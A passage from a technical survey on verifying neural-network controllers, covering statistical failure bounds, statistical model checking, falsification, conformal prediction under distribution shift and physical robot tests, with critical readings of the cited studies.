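Sometimes the property is true but no certificate of the chosen form exists. In the running example, without disturbances, every trajectory that starts strictly between −5 and 5 eventually reaches the goal, but no ReLU network can be a ranking function for all of these starts. The network's output has some upper limit C on this interval, so a decrease of ε at each step would bring every trajectory to the goal within C/ε steps. But the number of steps a trajectory needs grows without limit as its start approaches 5. The designer would have to exclude starts close to 5 or use a certificate without an upper limit.

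Abate lists results that guarantee a supermartingale certificate exists whenever certain properties hold, but says necessary conditions are a newer and less explored subject. These results do not provide a way to find the certificate, and because safety over unbounded time is undecidable in general, no search can succeed for every safe system. Žikelić and colleagues do not guarantee that their algorithm will return a controller, or that its probability bounds will be close to the true values.

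## Statistical evidence from simulated and physical runs

Checking a certificate requires the plant's equations, or at least a limit on how fast its behaviour can change from one state to the next. Some plants are available only as a large simulator or a physical machine, and some networks are too big for any solver. In these cases, an engineer can still run the closed loop many times, check each trajectory against the formula, and use the results to bound the probability of failure.

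### What a clean record supports

Suppose each run starts from a state drawn at random, independently of the other runs, and violates the formula with probability q. The probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is larger than 1 − δ^(1/n), this probability is less than δ. After n clean runs, the engineer can therefore state with confidence 1 − δ that

q ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n)

The confidence level describes the test procedure, which leads to a false statement with probability at most δ, whatever the true value of q. For 95 per cent confidence, the bound is close to 3/n. Thus 2,995 clean runs support a failure probability below 0.1 per cent, and 10,000 support about 0.03 per cent. The method's main advantage is that the bound does not depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables. Its weakness is that very small bounds require many runs, with a bound of one in a million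 taking about three million clean runs.

If some runs fail, the Clopper–Pearson bound applies instead. It is the largest failure probability q for which that many failures or fewer would still have a probability of at least δ. With one failure, the engineer needs 4,742 runs instead of 2,995 to support the same bound of 0.1 per cent.

All these bounds average over the starting states. Suppose the running example has no noise, starts anywhere between 0 and 5.001 with equal probability, and has to come within 0.5 of zero in 100 steps. Every start from 5 upwards fails, but these starts make up only 0.02 per cent of the interval, so a batch of 10,000 runs has a 13.5 per cent chance of missing them all. If it does, the engineer would report a failure probability of at most 0.03 per cent, which is correct even though the loop fails every time it starts at 5.0005. A set-based proof has to cover every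 starting state, so it could not succeed here.

The average also depends on how often each start occurs. With normal noise of standard deviation 0.5, the probability of leaving |x| ≤ 4 in one step averages 0.011 per cent over starts spread evenly between −3 and 3, but it is 24 times higher from x = 3. A machine that usually starts near 3 would therefore fail much more often than the test average. The interval models of Sun and colleagues avoid this problem because their bounds hold for every state in a cell.

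Independent runs can be hard to get with physical machines. A hundred runs in one afternoon share the same battery, floor and sensor calibration, so they provide little evidence about a different floor.

### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking uses random runs to decide whether the probability of satisfying a formula is above or below a threshold p. Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020) applied it to neural controllers and STL formulas in *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their program simulates runs in batches and, after each batch, calculates how likely such a result would be if the true probability were on the other side of p. It stops when this value falls below a chosen significance level. If all N runs have succeeded, the value is pᴺ, which is equivalent to the zero-failure bound. With p = 0.9 and a significance level of 1 per cent, 44 successful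 runs with no failures are enough to conclude that the probability is above p.

The largest test by Zarei and colleagues used a simulated two-legged robot. Its controller has two hidden layers of 400 ReLU units and sets the torques of six joints, and they considered this network beyond the verification tools of the time. The formula requires the robot to walk a certain distance within five seconds without falling, drifting too far sideways or tilting by more than 45 degrees. The feet start with random positions and velocities. Each decision took between 7 and 160 runs on average, and less than a second of computation. The method needs few runs when the true probability is far from the threshold. The study's tables and text disagree about some of the verdicts, so the run counts are better evidence of how much sampling the method needs than of how well the controllers perform.

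The stopping rule also weakens the claim. Zarei and colleagues state that the probability of a wrong answer is at most the chosen significance level, but this cannot be true for every controller, because the program repeatedly checks the same growing sample. If the threshold is 50 per cent and the true probability is just below it, the share of successes fluctuates around the threshold until it is far enough away to stop the program, and almost half the time it is then on the wrong side. An engineer can avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance or by dividing the permitted error among the checks.

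### Searching for a violation

Random runs are a poor way to find rare violations. In the running example, disturbances of up to 0.5 can push the state from 3 past 4 in seven steps, as shown earlier. If the disturbances are independent and spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, this happens in about one in 1.3 billion runs.

Falsification deliberately searches for such runs. A program varies the starting state and the disturbances to make the robustness as low as possible, and stops if it becomes negative. In the example, the program might try only constant disturbances, from −0.5 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. Only the last, 0.5, causes a violation, with a robustness of −0.29. This single trajectory disproves the safety claim for the model, although the real machine may never encounter seven such disturbances in a row.

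Manganaris and colleagues class falsification among the methods with weaker guarantees than verification, because failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists. For example, suppose a program starts from x = 3 with no disturbance and repeatedly makes small changes to the disturbances to reduce the robustness of □[0,7](|x| ≤ 4). The robustness is 1, determined by the state at step 0. The next state cannot exceed 3 unless the first disturbance is above 0.4, so small changes do not affect the robustness, and the program stops without finding the violation.

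The engineer also cannot apply the zero-failure bound to these runs, because the bound requires independent runs from a fixed distribution and a search chooses each run based on earlier ones.

### Conformal prediction of the robustness

Counting successes ignores how close each run came to failing. Conformal prediction uses these margins to give a lower bound on the robustness of the next run. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) was an early application of it to this kind of problem.

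The engineer collects K calibration runs and computes the robustness of each. The method assumes that these runs and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent runs from one distribution meet this condition. The method assumes nothing else about the plant, the controller or the noise. The robustness of the next run is then equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the ranking, so it falls below the k-th lowest calibration value with probability at most k/(K + 1). To allow a failure probability of δ, the engineer sets k to δ(K + 1), rounded down.

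Suppose the noise in the running example has standard deviation 0.2, and an engineer simulates 99 runs of the five-step formula from random starts between −3 and 3. The five lowest robustness values might be −0.31, −0.02, 0.09, 0.14 and 0.18. With δ = 0.05, k is 5, so with probability at least 95 per cent the next run has a robustness of at least 0.18 and therefore satisfies the formula. For a probability of 99 per cent, k is 1 and the bound is −0.31, which does not establish that the formula holds. For 99.5 per cent, k would be zero, so 99 runs give no bound.

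The 95 per cent is an average over possible calibration samples as well as over new runs. With 99 calibration runs, the true figure for a particular sample typically differs from 95 by about two percentage points. The binomial bound has a confidence level separate from the success probability. With two failures in the same 99 runs, it gives a success probability of at least 93.8 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

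### When deployment differs from calibration

A simulator is never identical to the machine, so runs on the machine are not exchangeable with simulated ones. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, assume that the distributions of simulated and physical runs differ by at most ε. One measure they use is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two distributions. If a bound holds with probability 1 − δ + ε in the simulator, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ on the machine.

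The method works while the system is running. In one example, an F-16 aircraft must stay at least 60 feet above the ground from step 0 to step 105. After 100 steps, a recurrent network predicts the aircraft's height over the remaining five. The calibration score is the predicted robustness minus the true robustness, so a large score means the prediction was too optimistic. The method subtracts a high quantile of these scores from the current flight's predicted robustness to get a lower bound on its true robustness.

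Zhao and colleagues used 2,000 calibration trajectories and aimed for a probability of 80 per cent. Without a shift, the method would subtract the 1,601st smallest score, since 0.8 × 2,001 is 1,600.8. They estimated ε as 0.142, so the robust version needed a probability of 94.2 per cent in the simulator and subtracted the 1,885th smallest score. They ran the experiment 50 times, with 100 test trajectories each time. When they applied the method directly to the robustness of the whole formula, only the robust version reached the 80 per cent target.

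This tests the statistics more than it tests the gap between simulation and flight, because both sets of trajectories came from one simulated flight with added noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for deployment. Zhao and colleagues estimated ε by comparing scores from both distributions, which requires deployment data. They acknowledge that ε is often unknown in practice and treat it as a setting that makes the method more cautious.

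The correction also fails when the shift ε is at least δ, because the method then gives no finite bound, however many calibration runs there are. A shift of 0.142 therefore rules out a 95 per cent guarantee, and a 99.9 per cent guarantee requires a shift below 0.001.

Another option is to weight the calibration runs. In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) weight each trajectory by the estimated ratio of its likelihood in deployment to its likelihood in training. They do this to learn STL formulas from data, but the same weighting could apply to the robustness of a controller's runs. The guarantee would then depend on how accurate the estimated ratios are.

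In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) use conformal prediction inside the control loop. A learned policy sets the throttle of a simulated F-16, and the airspeed has to stay close to a target during the last seconds of each run. A shield predicts the airspeed a few steps ahead, adds the calibrated error, and adjusts the throttle if the worst-case robustness is not positive. They compared the shielded policy with the policy alone and with a simple filter that limits how quickly the throttle can change. They made the conditions steadily harsher, ending with a different aerodynamic model, a throttle limit, sensor noise, delay and a sudden change of target. The table shows how many of 20 runs succeeded.

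| Conditions | Requirement | Policy alone | Simple filter | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | within 5% for 10 s | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mild | within 4% for 8 s | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Moderate | within 3% for 6 s | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Strong | within 2% for 5 s | 12 | 15 | 19 |

Beirami and Islam conclude that the shield gives a strong probabilistic guarantee under distribution shift, but 20 runs are too few to support this. At 95 per cent confidence, 20 successes out of 20 are consistent with a failure probability of up to 14 per cent, and 19 out of 20 with up to 22 per cent. The shield's advantage over the policy alone in the strongest test is unlikely to be due to chance. Its advantage over the simple filter could be due to chance, because two equally good methods would produce a gap this large in the shield's favour about one time in 11. The requirement also became stricter as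 the conditions became harsher, so the table does not show how much each change contributed to the failures.

The conformal guarantee does not close this gap. Beirami and Islam calibrated the single-step prediction error, at the 70 per cent level, on runs of the unshielded policy under nominal conditions. The stressed runs and any runs in which the shield changes the throttle come from a different distribution.

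### What the machine adds

Runs on the real machine can expose faults in the assumptions that the simulator and the proof share. Model errors and sensor errors can each invalidate a proof about the running example, as shown at the start, and so can a delay. Suppose the state starts at x = 3 and the controller receives each measurement one step late, with 3 as its first reading. The state still comes within 0.5 of zero at step 5, so the bounded formula holds. But when |x| is at most 1, the loop is now x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − x(t−1), whose oscillations neither grow nor shrink. The state swings between about −1 and 1 indefinitely, so the delay makes the stronger formula ◇□(|x| ≤ 0.5) false. Actuators that respond slowly or deliver less force than the model assumes can cause similar problems.

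Physical tests rarely include enough runs to support a small failure probability, and the PiCar's laps were also too few. But physical tests can still show whether the machine behaves as the model predicts. Wang and colleagues made this comparison in their 2023 study of composed networks, using a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot3. Its ReLU networks have two hidden layers of 40 units. The robot had to visit two regions in a fixed order and avoid three obstacles.

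The program calculated the reachable set for each step by simulating 600,000 states, drawing a convex hull around the results and enlarging it by 0.03 in every direction. With probability at least 0.9996, each set contains all the states the model can reach at that step. The probability that this holds for all 43 steps of the task is at least 98.29 per cent. This figure measures confidence in the calculation about the model and does not predict how often the real robot will succeed.

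Wang and colleagues then ran the robot from 11 starting states, and it completed the task every time. They chose these states themselves, and even if the states had been random, 11 successes would allow a failure probability of up to 24 per cent. Some trajectories went slightly outside the calculated sets, which should almost never happen if the model is right. Wang and colleagues suspect errors in the model and in the robot's estimate of its own position. The proof does not account for the robot's success in these runs, because its assumptions did not hold.

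In a further run, the robot had oil on one wheel. The model allowed disturbances of at most 0.002 in each state variable, and slipping can cause larger ones. The robot left the calculated sets and hit an obstacle. A larger disturbance limit might have covered the slipping, but it would also have enlarged the sets. In a similar simulated task, enlarging the hulls by 0.1 instead of 0.03 made them overlap an obstacle, so the program could no longer prove that the robot was safe.
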